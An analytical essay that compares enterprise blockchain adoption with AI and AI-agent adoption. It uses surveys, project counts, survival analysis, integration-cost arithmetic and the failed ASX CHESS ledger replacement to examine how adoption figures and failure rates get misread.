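Enthusiasm still kept rising. The share of executives who ranked blockchain among their company's top five priorities went from 43% in 2018 to 53% in 2019 and 55% in 2020, according to Deloitte (2020). In both 2018 and 2019, about 40% planned to invest $5 million or more. Deloitte suggested that the mix of growing enthusiasm and fewer deployments "could reflect a growing pragmatism" and might even be a sign of the technology's health. It's hard to think of a survey result that would have contradicted this interpretation.

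The share reporting a system in production recovered to 39% in 2020, about half the share that respondents in 2018 had expected for 2019. In 2021 the firm devoted the survey mainly to digital assets such as cryptocurrencies and gave less prominence to the question about enterprise systems. We.trade and TradeLens closed in 2022.

Rauchs and colleagues found in 2019 that over half of network operators planned a significant increase in their budget. Many may well have done so, since IDC's estimate of worldwide blockchain spending rose by about half between 2019 and 2020. But a company can raise its budget even if the other companies needed for a shared ledger don't join.

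Suppose a blockchain ledger needs five firms, and each firm that plans to go live has an 80% chance of following through. A surveyor who asks each firm separately will record five sincere plans to go live, but if the chances are independent, all five firms will follow through only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). An AI agent that needs only one firm, with the same chance of following through, would go live 80% of the time. So a plan to deploy an agent should predict what happens better than a plan to join a blockchain network did.

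### How many companies use AI

In the best-known AI survey, by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents say they work for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one business function (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). The Census Bureau's figure for US businesses is 25.0% (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The pollster Gallup asks workers instead of companies. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a fourth survey, which asks only about generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images.

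| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 1,719 people in 97 countries, mostly senior | The organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89% |
| Census Bureau, late 2026 (Lichtenberg) | US businesses, most of them small | The business used AI in any function in the last two weeks | 25% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | A random sample of US employees | The employee uses AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% |
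| Gallup, August 2026 | The same employees | The employee uses AI at work daily | 16% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, May 2026 (Nordqvist) | Employed US adults aged 18 to 64 | The worker used generative AI for the job | 45% |

McKinsey's respondents resemble the volunteers in step 4 more than the firms in step 1. Of the 1,490 who described their own use of AI, 654 held a top post such as chief executive, and another 424 were executives or senior managers. Over a third of all respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for having too many replies from one country but not from large companies. The 89% is therefore a share of respondents, not of companies.

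McKinsey has also changed what it counts. In 2017 a company had to use AI in a core part of the business or at scale, and in 2020 it had to have adopted AI in at least one function. Since 2025 regular use in one function has been enough, so a company qualifies if its marketing team regularly uses a chatbot. The share of companies that qualify rose only from 88% to 89% in the past year, but it had little room left to rise.

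The Census question is stricter, and its wording has changed. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10% did, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Until then the Bureau had asked about AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions", and the new wording raised the share to about 18%.

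The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). To comply with an executive order, it now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. The 25.0% figure dates from after the change, and nobody can yet tell whether the new wording raised or lowered it.

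The months in between are safer to compare because the question stayed the same. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), overall use stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Willison's chart of the Census data, which averages six survey rounds per point, shows use among firms with 250 or more employees rising from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October, still well below McKinsey's nine in ten.

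The Census survey also has flaws. Allen notes that the Bureau sends it to about 200,000 firms at a time and gets about 20,000 answers, and that 10–11% of respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. Employees may also be using chatbots without telling anyone. Executives may feel some pressure to report that their company uses AI, which would raise the adoption rates found in surveys of senior leaders.

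A share of employees is easily mistaken for a share of companies. In August 2026, 49% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI, but further down the same page Gallup writes that "49% of U.S. organizations have begun integrating AI". A firm of 5,000 people is 500 times as likely to appear in a sample of workers as a firm of ten, so the employee figure can be correct while only a quarter of businesses use AI.

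None of these shares measures how much people use AI. In the survey Nordqvist describes, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their job, but it accounted for only 6.3% of working hours. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, while executives averaged 1.5 hours a week with it. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration or mental effort.

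### Whether AI use is really rising

Blockchain surveys showed growing interest in a technology that companies barely used, so a forecaster should ask whether the same is true of AI surveys. The best check is a measure that doesn't rely on executives interested in the topic. The Census Bureau surveys businesses of every kind, and the share reporting AI use has risen under each wording of its question. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers directly, the share reporting AI use rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026.

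Payments are another check because they record what companies did rather than what they said. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, in which case "all businesses" means Ramp's customers. They are probably keener on software than the average firm, so the reported share is likely too high. The rise since late 2022 is harder to dismiss. A company can pay for an AI product without using it, but the payment is better evidence of use than the consulting fees in IDC's blockchain figures.

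The gap between kinds of survey is also narrowing. The think tank Brookings cites a 2025 comparison by Baily and colleagues in which AI use was about 9% in the Census survey and 72% in McKinsey's, a ratio of eight to one. The ratio is now less than four to one, partly because the Census Bureau broadened its question and partly because McKinsey's figure is nearing its ceiling.

Comparable measures of blockchain use, such as Contour's monthly transactions and Ohio's cryptocurrency tax payments, showed very little activity. So AI surveys that rely on senior staff who volunteer to respond appear to exaggerate how many firms use AI, but the growth they report is real, unlike the growth reported in blockchain surveys.

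### What companies expect of AI, and what they then do

Expectations about AI can be wrong in a different way. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce over the next year. In the 2026 survey, 14% reported that it had. Most respondents differed between the two surveys, but Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both.

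Respondents overestimated job gains as well as job losses from AI over the year. Although 13% had expected AI to increase their workforce, only 8% reported an increase. Counting increases and decreases together, 45% expected a change and 22% saw one, while two thirds reported little or no change.

This year 39% expect cuts. If expectations come true at the same rate as in the earlier year (14 ÷ 32), about 17% will report cuts by mid-2027. That estimate is only a starting point because it rests on a single year. Answers also depend on who is asked. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expect it to add 0.5%.

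Companies are much better at predicting whether they will use AI at all. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use it in six months, and *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares those answers with actual use six months later. The average miss was within two percentage points, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied a lot between industries. A two-point miss matters much more when 5% of firms use AI than when 20% do.

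Firms' forecasts of AI use have also shifted from too high to too low. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. Adoption then exceeded expectations for a short period. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI by the second quarter of 2026, and just over 21% were. The latest share is 2.3 points higher than firms predicted six months earlier, Lichtenberg reports, and 28.2% now expect to be using AI in six months.

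Deloitte's blockchain survey, by contrast, had implied 75%, but the actual figure was 23%. The AI figures come from a broader sample and cover a shorter period, which makes forecasting easier. Still, cutting companies' stated AI plans by two thirds, as the blockchain record might suggest, would have badly underestimated AI use in 2026, though halving their expected changes in headcount would have been roughly right.

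### How far to trust the figures on agents

The figures on agents are less certain, because so far they come mainly from surveys like McKinsey's. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue say their organisation is scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

With 595 respondents from large organisations, chance would typically move the 40% by about two points, so it is unlikely to explain the 13-point rise. The share of large organisations not using agents barely changed, from 30% to 27%, while the share still experimenting or piloting fell from 43% to 33%, so companies that had been trying agents seem to have moved on to wider use. Deloitte's deployment figure, by contrast, fell over the year in which its respondents had expected it to double.

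But McKinsey sets no minimum for "scaling." A company that extends its invoice agent from one department to three could say it is scaling, even if a clerk still approves every payment. By the stages used for blockchain projects, that is a larger pilot, not production. The "at least one function" rule also raises the number, since no more than 12% of respondents report scaling agents in any single business function.

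Neither the Census Bureau nor Gallup publishes a comparable count of agents. The Census question gives "virtual agents" as an example of AI, but a firm that uses only a chatbot or voice recognition can also answer yes, so growth in overall AI use doesn't show that agents are in routine use.

A forecaster can still estimate how much to discount the 40%. McKinsey's figure for AI use in general is 89%, while the Census figure for US firms with 250 or more employees is 40.7%. If respondents overstate their use of agents by the same proportion, the 40% becomes about 18%. That discount is probably too large, since a company with $1 billion in revenue usually has far more than 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50–60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI around the end of 2025, which gives 22–27% instead. These estimates may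 be too high, because "scaling agents" is a vaguer claim than "using AI" and respondents may exaggerate it more.

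## How pilots reach production or stop

Surveys like McKinsey's record what stage companies say they have reached. To learn how often projects finish, researchers have to list individual projects and track what became of each. This can show what share of projects complete each step from announcement to live use, and how long each step takes. Suppose half of all proofs of concept lead to a pilot, half of those pilots go live, and each step takes a year. A quarter of the projects will reach production, but a count at eighteen months would find none there.

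### 271 supply-chain projects

In May and June 2020, two researchers at University College London searched company websites, news articles and databases for blockchain projects in supply chains. *An Analysis of Blockchain Adoption in Supply Chains Between 2010 and 2020* (Vadgama and Tasca, 2020) lists the 271 projects they found and assigns each to one of four stages.

| Stage in June 2020 | Definition | Share | Projects |
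|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Successful, deployed in industry, and available for clients to buy and use | 23.2% | 63 |
| Pilot | Past the idea stage, in a trial or proof of concept | 45.4% | 123 |
| Development | Still an idea | 21.8% | 59 |
| Failed | Confirmed as abandoned, dead social media accounts, a website taken down, or no update for over a year | 9.6% | 26 |

The list includes more than enterprise blockchain projects. Start-ups led 64% of the projects, and nearly a quarter of all projects ran on Ethereum, a public blockchain.

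These counts give two different success rates. The 63 projects in production were 23% of all 271 projects and 71% of the 89 that had either gone live or failed. The share that would eventually go live was still unknown, because 182 projects were in development or in a pilot. That share would be 23% if all 182 stopped and 90%, or 245 of 271, if all of them went live.

The founding years help a little. Vadgama and Tasca give only percentages for each year, but these are precise enough to calculate the number of projects in each.

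| Founded | Projects | In production | Failed | Still in development or pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 54 | 15 (28%) | 4 (7%) | 35 (65%) |
| 2017 | 71 | 22 (31%) | 9 (13%) | 40 (56%) |
| 2018 to mid-2020, plus five before 2014 | 146 | 26 (18%) | 13 (9%) | 107 (73%) |

By mid-2020, the projects from 2014–2016 were at least three and a half years old, and almost two thirds of them were still unfinished. Vadgama and Tasca suggest that supply-chain projects may simply take many years, or that organisations may present abandoned projects as active, either to avoid admitting failure or to revive them if the market improves. If the second explanation is common, the share that eventually goes live is much closer to 23% than to 90%. Of the 125 projects founded from 2014 to 2017, 37 had gone live by mid-2020. If the younger projects did no better, the final share would be around 30%.

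Even the count of 63 projects in production is doubtful, because a start-up that had put a product on sale could be included without having any customers. *An Analysis of Blockchain Adoption in Supply Chains Between 2010 and 2020* (2021), the journal version of the paper, renames "production" as "market-ready" and "failed" as "inactive", and warns readers not to take the new labels as success and failure.

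This probably explains why start-ups did best, with 50 of their 174 projects in production. Consortia, which are closer to what banks and shipping lines were attempting, had 4 of 40. A start-up can declare its own product ready, but a consortium has to persuade its members to use what it builds. The consortium projects were also younger, as none began before 2016.

A stricter definition gives a much lower rate. *Blockchain in agriculture* (2021) covers about 80 farming and food projects, of which only five (6%) had become a full part of normal operations. Vadgama and Tasca counted 24 of 107 farming and grocery projects (22%) as in production. A 2018 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, cited in IMD's *What the Strait of Hormuz crisis shows executives about supply chains*, found that 3% of supply-chain blockchain initiatives were running at scale.

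Nobody seems to have published a new count of the 271 projects, although the agriculture survey recommends checking which of its own projects were still running. The fate of a few famous systems suggests that such a check would have lowered the figures. TradeLens was live in June 2020, and its owners announced its closure in November 2022. Walmart later shelved its food-tracking system, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Puts Pricey Blockchain Food Tracking Platform On Ice*.

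In January 2020, Gartner (2020) forecast that 80% of supply-chain blockchain initiatives would remain at the proof-of-concept or pilot stage through 2022. Five months later, 67% of the projects Vadgama and Tasca studied were in development or pilot, and another 10% had failed. The forecast looks reasonable based on those numbers, but testing it properly would require a count from the end of 2022.

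### Counting projects that have not finished

Statisticians call data like these censored because some cases had not reached an outcome when they were counted, as when a medical trial ends while most of the patients are still alive. The success rate is 71% if the unfinished blockchain projects are left out and 23% if they are treated as failures.

Survival analysis falls between the two. As *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (2022) explains, it counts a project that is still active for as long as researchers observed it, then removes it from the calculation without treating it as dead. About 62% of the projects in that study were censored in this way.

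Suppose a company started ten pilots, six of them two years ago and four a year ago. Two of the older pilots stopped in their first year, and another stopped in its second.

1. All ten pilots have been through a first year, and eight survived it, so the chance of surviving the first year is 8/10.
2. Only four pilots have been through a second year, and three survived it, so the chance of surviving the second year is 3/4.
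3. The estimated chance of lasting two years is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, published in 1958, can estimate the two-year survival rate of pilots even when some haven't been running for two years. It multiplies together the values of (1 − *d*/*n*) for every period, where *n* is the number of projects under observation at the start of the period and *d* is the number that stop during it. Seven of the ten pilots are still running, but 70% is too high an estimate because four of them haven't yet faced their second year. Looking only at the six older pilots gives 50%, which ignores the fact that all four newer ones survived their first year.

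The method requires the date when each project stopped or went live, which Vadgama and Tasca did not publish. It also assumes that unfinished cases will turn out much like finished ones, which is doubtful for blockchain. Projects founded in 2018, at the height of the funding boom, had the highest failure rate of any year (12 of 83, or 14%) although they were among the youngest. Unlike patients, pilots can end in two ways, by going live or by stopping, and each needs its own rate.

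### How long each step took

Rauchs and colleagues found that the 67 live networks in the Cambridge study took a median of 25 months to go from proof of concept to production. Reaching a pilot took about 18 months, and getting from there to production took about seven. Either step could take as little as three months or more than two years. Some small networks with a simple purpose went live within six months of starting a proof of concept, while some large ones with legal and regulatory obstacles took more than four and a half years.

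The true typical time was probably longer, because the sample includes only networks that had gone live by the spring of 2019. This favors quick projects, since one that began its proof of concept in January 2017 and took three years would have been excluded. The sample also can't be used to estimate how many projects never finished.

Even so, the durations help interpret the 2020 count. A project founded in 2018 was between 18 and 30 months old in June 2020. If it followed the Cambridge median, it would have had about a 50% chance of being live by then, even if it was certain to succeed eventually. The large share of recent projects that were unfinished is therefore weak evidence of failure. The unfinished projects from 2014–2016 are much stronger evidence, because they had already taken longer than most of the successful networks in the Cambridge study.

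Reaching production didn't guarantee lasting use either. Rauchs and colleagues found little use of most networks after launch and expected the networks to take years to have a significant impact. Several closed before that could happen. We.trade closed in 2022, Maersk and IBM wound down TradeLens in early 2023, and Contour was handling only a few transactions a day in the year it closed. None of these counts measured lasting use, and at least some of the 63 projects in production in 2020 must have failed to achieve it.

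### How 8% active became 92% failed

The claim that 92% of blockchain projects failed comes from Deloitte's *Evolution of blockchain technology* (2017), a study of GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Deloitte's analysts used keywords to find 86,034 blockchain projects there. They counted a project as active if someone had updated it in the previous six months, and 8% were active.

Few of these resembled a bank's pilot. Organisations owned about 11% of them, and the rest belonged to individuals, who were often trying out an idea. The median project had one contributor. Of the projects owned by organisations, 15% were active, compared with 7% of those owned by individuals. Deloitte also noted that about 90% of all GitHub projects become idle, so blockchain projects were about as likely to go idle as any others, and those run by organisations somewhat less so.

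Deloitte's 8% figure measured how recently people had updated their code, but its meaning changed as others repeated it. Becker's Hospital Review applied it to the nearly 27,000 projects started in 2016, although Deloitte had calculated it for projects from all years. PYMNTS's *Majority Of 26K Blockchain Projects Abandoned Within Months Of Launching* made the same mistake in its title but reported the study accurately in the text. The Express Tribune wrote that 92% of projects "bit the dust". In the academic literature, *Managing Blockchain Systems and Applications* (Labazova, Kazan and colleagues, 2021) cited Deloitte for the statement that 92% of 26,000 projects launched in 2016, with more than $1.5 billion invested in them, were "defunct or indefinitely delayed". It thus treated a measure of code updates as a failure rate for funded business projects.

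Adelgren, in *The True Impact of Blockchain for Global Supply Chains*, also repeats the 92%, but doubts whether every early experiment that doesn't work out should count as a failure. The objection is fair, particularly for experiments that took one programmer a weekend. Smaller studies of similar projects also give different results. For example, *Blockchain for social good* (2018) found that 23 of 38 open-source projects, or 60%, were still alive.

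*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) used a measure close to Deloitte's on 27 code repositories for testing how well machine-learning models handle unusual or hostile inputs. By January 2026, 22 of the 27 (81%) had gone 180 days without an update, compared with Deloitte's 92%, although the AI sample is tiny and specialised. The comparison mainly shows that most open-source projects become inactive, and does not indicate how many companies use either technology.

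### How "will require replacement" became "failed"

In *The AI hype is just like the blockchain frenzy*, the marketing lecturer Gediminas Lipnickas (2025) argued that companies were repeating with AI the mistakes they had made with blockchain. As evidence, he wrote that "about 90% of enterprise blockchain solutions failed by mid-2019".

The claim is almost certainly wrong. In mid-2019 many of the live networks in the Cambridge study were less than a year old, and the best-known closures came three or four years later. A year after Lipnickas's date, Vadgama and Tasca classed fewer than 10% of their projects as failed. Even if they had counted every project that had not reached production as a failure, the rate would have been 77%.

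Lipnickas's claim most likely comes from a forecast that Gartner published on 3 June 2019. Gartner predicted that by 2021, 90% of current enterprise blockchain implementations would "require replacement within 18 months" to stay competitive and secure. Companies often replace software that still works, and Gartner's complaint was about an immature market in which it expected no dominant platform within five years. The news site The Block reported the forecast as *90% of enterprise blockchain solutions will be obsolete by 2021* and wrote in the text, citing another outlet, that 90% of implementations would "fail by 2021". Lipnickas's sentence has the same percentage, the same phrase, "enterprise blockchain solutions", and the date of the forecast, so it seems to have turned a prediction about 2021 into a result for 2019.

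Lipnickas cites no source in the text, so this remains an inference, and another source is possible. A month earlier, Gartner (2019) had predicted that 90% of supply-chain blockchain initiatives would suffer "blockchain fatigue" by 2023. The Register (2019) reported that nine in ten projects "will have come unstuck" by then, and Fudzilla's *90 percent of blockchain projects doomed* (2019) described the projects as already faltering. But Gartner's forecast covered only supply chains, and its wording is less similar to Lipnickas's.

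Other high failure rates are no better supported. Wilson (2020), in *Taking Blockchain from Proof of Concept to Production*, estimated that 80–90% of enterprise projects never got past a proof of concept or pilot. That is an analyst's judgment, though it is not far from the 77% that were not in production in the 2020 count. *Top Three Reasons Why Enterprise Blockchain Projects Fail* (2020) put the share that reach production at "as few as 5%" and added Gartner's prediction that 90% of those would need replacing. Together, these figures would leave one project in 200 that reached production and did not need replacing. In January 2023, Security Boulevard's *9 Reasons Blockchain Projects Fail (And How to Succeed)* (2023) gave a failure rate of "at least 95%" without citing a source.

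### The 95% of AI pilots

Two and a half years later, the same percentage was reported for AI. Estrada (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that about 5% of companies' AI pilots achieved rapid revenue growth and that the vast majority stalled. The figure came from a report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) describes its findings as preliminary. They are based on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviews with people from 52 organisations, and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, all conducted between January and June 2025. Estrada describes a different sample, with 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

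The 5% belongs to a series of steps. According to a summary in Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, 60% of organisations had evaluated AI systems built for particular tasks, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had one in production. The other 95% were therefore mostly organisations that had never run a pilot:

- 40% had not evaluated such a system.
- 40% had evaluated one but not piloted it.
- 15% had piloted one and not put it into production.

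A quarter of the organisations that had piloted task-specific systems (5 out of 20) reached production. The podcaster Robert Wiblin makes the same correction. General chatbots did better. More than 80% of organisations had tried them and about 40% had deployed them. An agent that checks invoices is more like a task-specific system than a general chatbot, so a quarter is the more relevant rate for agents.

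The study also defined success narrowly. According to the Marketing AI Institute, a project had to get beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance targets, and the researchers measured its financial return six months after the pilot. Christopher S. Penn's *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* (2025) quotes the report's caveat that six months might be too short to observe complex systems, "potentially understating success rates for longer-term implementations".

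In the Cambridge data, the median blockchain network took about seven months to get from pilot to production, so a study that followed each pilot for only six months would have missed at least half of the networks that eventually launched. NANDA's quarter also leaves out later launches, since some of the organisations still running a pilot in June 2025 will have gone live after that.

The sample was too small to give a precise success rate. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations whose staff gave interviews, about ten had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. A rate based on ten cases would typically vary by about 14 percentage points in either direction by chance alone. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes Wharton professor Kevin Werbach's call for NANDA to release its full data or retract the report.

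With these reservations, the quarter can be compared with the blockchain count. By June 2020, 186 of Vadgama and Tasca's projects had reached a pilot or production, and 63 of those (34%) were in production. If all 26 failed projects had also reached a pilot, the share would be 30%. About a third of blockchain pilots had therefore gone live, many after several years, compared with a quarter of organisations with AI pilots within about six months. The blockchain figure also uses a looser definition of production, which could include products with no users. The comparison is too rough to show that AI pilots do better, but it doesn't support the idea that they do much worse. The 95% has no blockchain equivalent, because nobody counted companies that had never tried a supply-chain blockchain as failed projects.

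### Abandoned AI projects

The other widely quoted figure from 2025 comes from an S&P Global Market Intelligence survey of about 1,000 companies in North America and Europe. It found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. This is a share of companies, so it doesn't mean 42% of projects failed. A company that dropped both of its two chatbots counts toward the 42%, while one that dropped nineteen of its forty projects does not.

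More usefully, the same survey found that the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its AI proofs of concept before they reached production. That figure is not directly comparable with the 9.6% of blockchain projects that had failed by 2020, though it is almost five times as high. S&P asked people inside companies, who know which experiments ended. Vadgama and Tasca looked from outside for dead websites and inactive accounts, so they could miss failed projects, because a company can leave a web page up for years at almost no cost. They also counted only publicised projects, whereas a company may run dozens of small AI tests that no outsider hears of.

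High abandonment can go with high adoption. A firm that tests ten invoice agents in a month and keeps the best has abandoned 90% of its proofs of concept and adopted an agent. Companies could rarely test shared ledgers this way, because each test needed the agreement of other companies and could take more than a year. The jump from 17% to 42% would be a bad sign if companies were giving up on AI altogether, but the rising use in the Census Bureau's data suggests that most were not. Companies may instead have started many more projects or become quicker to stop poor ones. Quick decisions also leave fewer projects with an unclear status, which made the blockchain count hard to interpret.

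### Agents in 2026

There are still no counts that follow individual AI agent projects from pilot to production, and forecasts such as Gartner's of cancelled agent projects can't replace them. The nearest substitute is the change between McKinsey's last two surveys. Among large organisations, 43% were experimenting with agents or piloting them in 2025, and the share scaling them rose by 13 points over the following year. If all the newly scaling organisations came from that 43%, about 30% of those experimenting or piloting (13 of every 43) moved to scaling within a year.

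McKinsey's rate for agents is close to the 30–34% for blockchain pilots, but agents reached that level in one year. The two rates have different weaknesses. A blockchain project could count as being in production with no users, and McKinsey sets no minimum for "scaling". McKinsey also counted organisations rather than individual agents, so an organisation that scales one agent and abandons five appears only as a success.

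The rate could be wrong by a lot, but the direction is harder to dismiss, since the share of companies that told Deloitte they had a blockchain system in production fell between 2018 and 2019. For agents, the equivalent of Contour's transaction count would be the number of invoices an agent settles each month without a clerk, which companies could get from their own payment records.

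## The cost of connecting to existing systems

A pilot can run beside a company's existing systems, but routine use usually requires connecting to them. That work is expensive, which helps explain why IDC's guides classify more than two thirds of blockchain spending as IT and business services.

### Where the cost arises

Suppose a wholesaler and its suppliers agree to move their invoices onto a shared ledger. The wholesaler then has to pay for several kinds of work:

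- Staff convert the old records. If the purchasing system lists a supplier as "Smith & Co" and the accounting system lists it as 40771, somebody has to match the two.
- The company runs the old and new systems side by side for some months, so that it can go back if the new one fails.
- Testers check that the new system gives the right results, including on the busiest day of the year.
- Security staff decide which records the system may read and which payments it may make.
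- Clerks learn a new routine and work more slowly while they learn it.
- The suppliers change their own software, sometimes on the same day.

The wholesaler can schedule most of this, but it can't schedule its suppliers' work. ASX, the Australian exchange operator, faced this problem in April 2026, when it replaced part of its clearing and settlement system over a weekend. Every market operator that used the system had to be ready to connect at 7 a.m. that Monday, and all of them were, according to ASX's *Implementation and Transition Working Group* (2026).

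### A fixed part and a part per use

Most of these costs come before the first live transaction. The total can therefore be written as a fixed part, *F*, plus a cost per use, *v*, multiplied by the number of uses, *n*:

Total cost = *F* + *v* × *n*

If the old way of working costs *c* per use, the new system pays for itself after *F* ÷ (*c* − *v*) uses.

Suppose a company pays a clerk $6 to process each invoice. Connecting an AI agent costs $200,000, after which each invoice costs $2: 50 cents for the AI model and $1.50 for a clerk's spot checks. The company saves $4 per invoice and breaks even after 50,000 invoices. If the clerk has to check every invoice thoroughly, raising the cost to $5 per invoice, the company breaks even after 200,000.

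A shared ledger does worse than an agent on this formula because each member pays its own *F*, while *n* depends on how many others join. If half of the wholesaler's suppliers stay on paper, *n* halves, and the wholesaler must also keep the paper system running.

### Replacing everything at once

The formula leaves out risk, which depends heavily on how a company divides up the work. Suppose a system does ten tasks, and a working replacement for each is worth $3 million to the company. Replacing all ten together costs $10 million. Replacing them one at a time costs $1.2 million each, or $12 million in total, because each replacement needs its own temporary link to the old system. Each replacement has an 80% chance of working.

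If the combined system is useless until all ten tasks work, and the tasks succeed or fail independently, its chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The company can then expect to lose $6.8 million (0.107 × 30 − 10). If it instead goes one task at a time, it can expect to gain $12 million (10 × (0.8 × 3 − 1.2)), even though it pays 20% more for the connections.

Assuming that the tasks succeed or fail independently favors the gradual approach, so suppose instead that all ten work or none does. The expected gain from replacing everything together is then $14 million (0.8 × 30 − 10). A company going task by task would stop after the first failure, so its expected gain is about $14.2 million (0.8 × (30 − 12) − 0.2 × 1.2). The expected gains are almost the same, but if the technology doesn't work, the company that replaces everything together loses $10 million, while the company going task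 by task loses $1.2 million.

Real projects rarely end at the first fault. Engineers repair the part that doesn't work, so a failure first appears as a delay, and the finished parts earn nothing until the repair is done.

### The Australian exchange's ledger

ASX's attempt to put its settlement system on a distributed ledger was a replacement of this kind. The fullest account is the Federal Court's ruling in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)* (Markovic, 2026), which relies on facts both sides agreed on.

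ASX's old system, CHESS, has run since about 1994. When an investor sells shares, CHESS works out what each side owes and records the change of ownership. In January 2016 ASX chose the New York firm Digital Asset to design a possible replacement, and in December 2017 it confirmed that the new system would use a distributed ledger. ASX planned to switch over in April 2021.

ASX announced a delay in March 2020, as the pandemic began, and that October it set a new launch date of April 2023, thirty months away. It announced two more delays in 2022 before saying in August that the system would not go live until late 2024 at the earliest (Griffiths, 2022, *ASX CHESS replacement project schedule delayed again*). After almost two years of further work, the launch was still more than two years away.

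Brokers and software vendors were spending money on the same timetable because ASX had asked them to prepare by building their own systems and interfaces. Markovic records that they did so "at significant expense and effort".

The October 2020 plan required ASX to open a test environment for software vendors in November 2021, with the code complete and running at full speed. Digital Asset was delivering late by then, and ASX opened the environment on time but with missing features and lower performance. In December, Digital Asset proposed delivering the complete, fast version in November 2022, five months before the planned launch. ASX rejected that schedule and spent the next two months trying to get earlier dates.

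### What Accenture found

In September 2022 ASX hired the consultancy Accenture to review the software. The accounting firm EY had called the system "fit for purpose" in an earlier review, but it had worked from documents, according to techpartner.news' *Accenture to review why ASX can't replace CHESS software*. Accenture spent twelve weeks interviewing staff at both companies and reading the design and a sample of the code.

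Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) reported that 63% of the planned scope had been delivered for testing. Much of the undelivered scope concerned speed and reliability. Accenture also expected redesigns to affect about 45% of the functions already delivered. If the two percentages measure scope in the same way, only about 35% of the system (0.63 × 0.55) had been delivered and was likely to remain unchanged. Accenture rated Digital Asset's delivery plan "high risk with low confidence" and made 45 recommendations.

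The design caused much of the trouble. Each transaction took time to travel to a computer that held a copy of the ledger, then to the ledger itself, and back. ASX had accepted this delay so that it could later offer brokers their own copies. A distributed system can make up for such delays by processing many transactions at once, but if two trades change the same broker's holding of the same share, one has to wait for the other. Digital Asset therefore combined transactions into batches, and nobody had fully tested the limits on batch size.

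Speed probably didn't stop TradeLens, but it is harder to achieve in share settlement, where thousands of trades may affect the same few large holdings. By contrast, most records about one shipping container have nothing to do with the next container.

ASX had also promised to disturb brokers as little as possible, so it carried over business rules from a 25-year-old central system. Accenture found that nobody had adapted those rules to a distributed system. Sparing other firms some integration work had made the new system harder to build. Accenture also saw little value for brokers in running every rule on the ledger, since ASX would guarantee the records anyway.

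On 17 November 2022 ASX paused the project and wrote off A$245–255 million, or A$172–179 million after tax, according to Markets Media's *ASX reassesses CHESS blockchain replacement*. The write-off didn't include what brokers and vendors had spent. *ASIC and RBA urge ASX to address ‘serious deficiencies’* (Bragg, 2022) reports that Joe Longo, who chaired the markets regulator, ASIC, called it "altogether unsatisfactory" that such findings came so late.

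### What ASX had told the market

On 10 February 2022 ASX announced that the project was "progressing well" and was on track for April 2023. The project's steering group had given it a "red" status in December, which could mean a material threat to the outcome, and the board had noted that status the day before the announcement. Managers told the board that the project was still on schedule because Digital Asset's chief executive had verbally promised the next delivery by early April. On 28 March ASX announced that a delay was very likely.

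ASIC sued in August 2024 over three statements. On 15 June 2026, the day the trial was due to start, ASX admitted that the words "progressing well" had been misleading. According to ASX (2026), ASIC dropped its claims over the other two, which concerned whether the project was on schedule. On 3 July Markovic ordered ASX to pay a penalty of A$20.5 million, about 4% of its net profit in the 2022 financial year, plus A$3 million towards ASIC's costs. ASIC accepted that ASX hadn't meant to mislead anyone.

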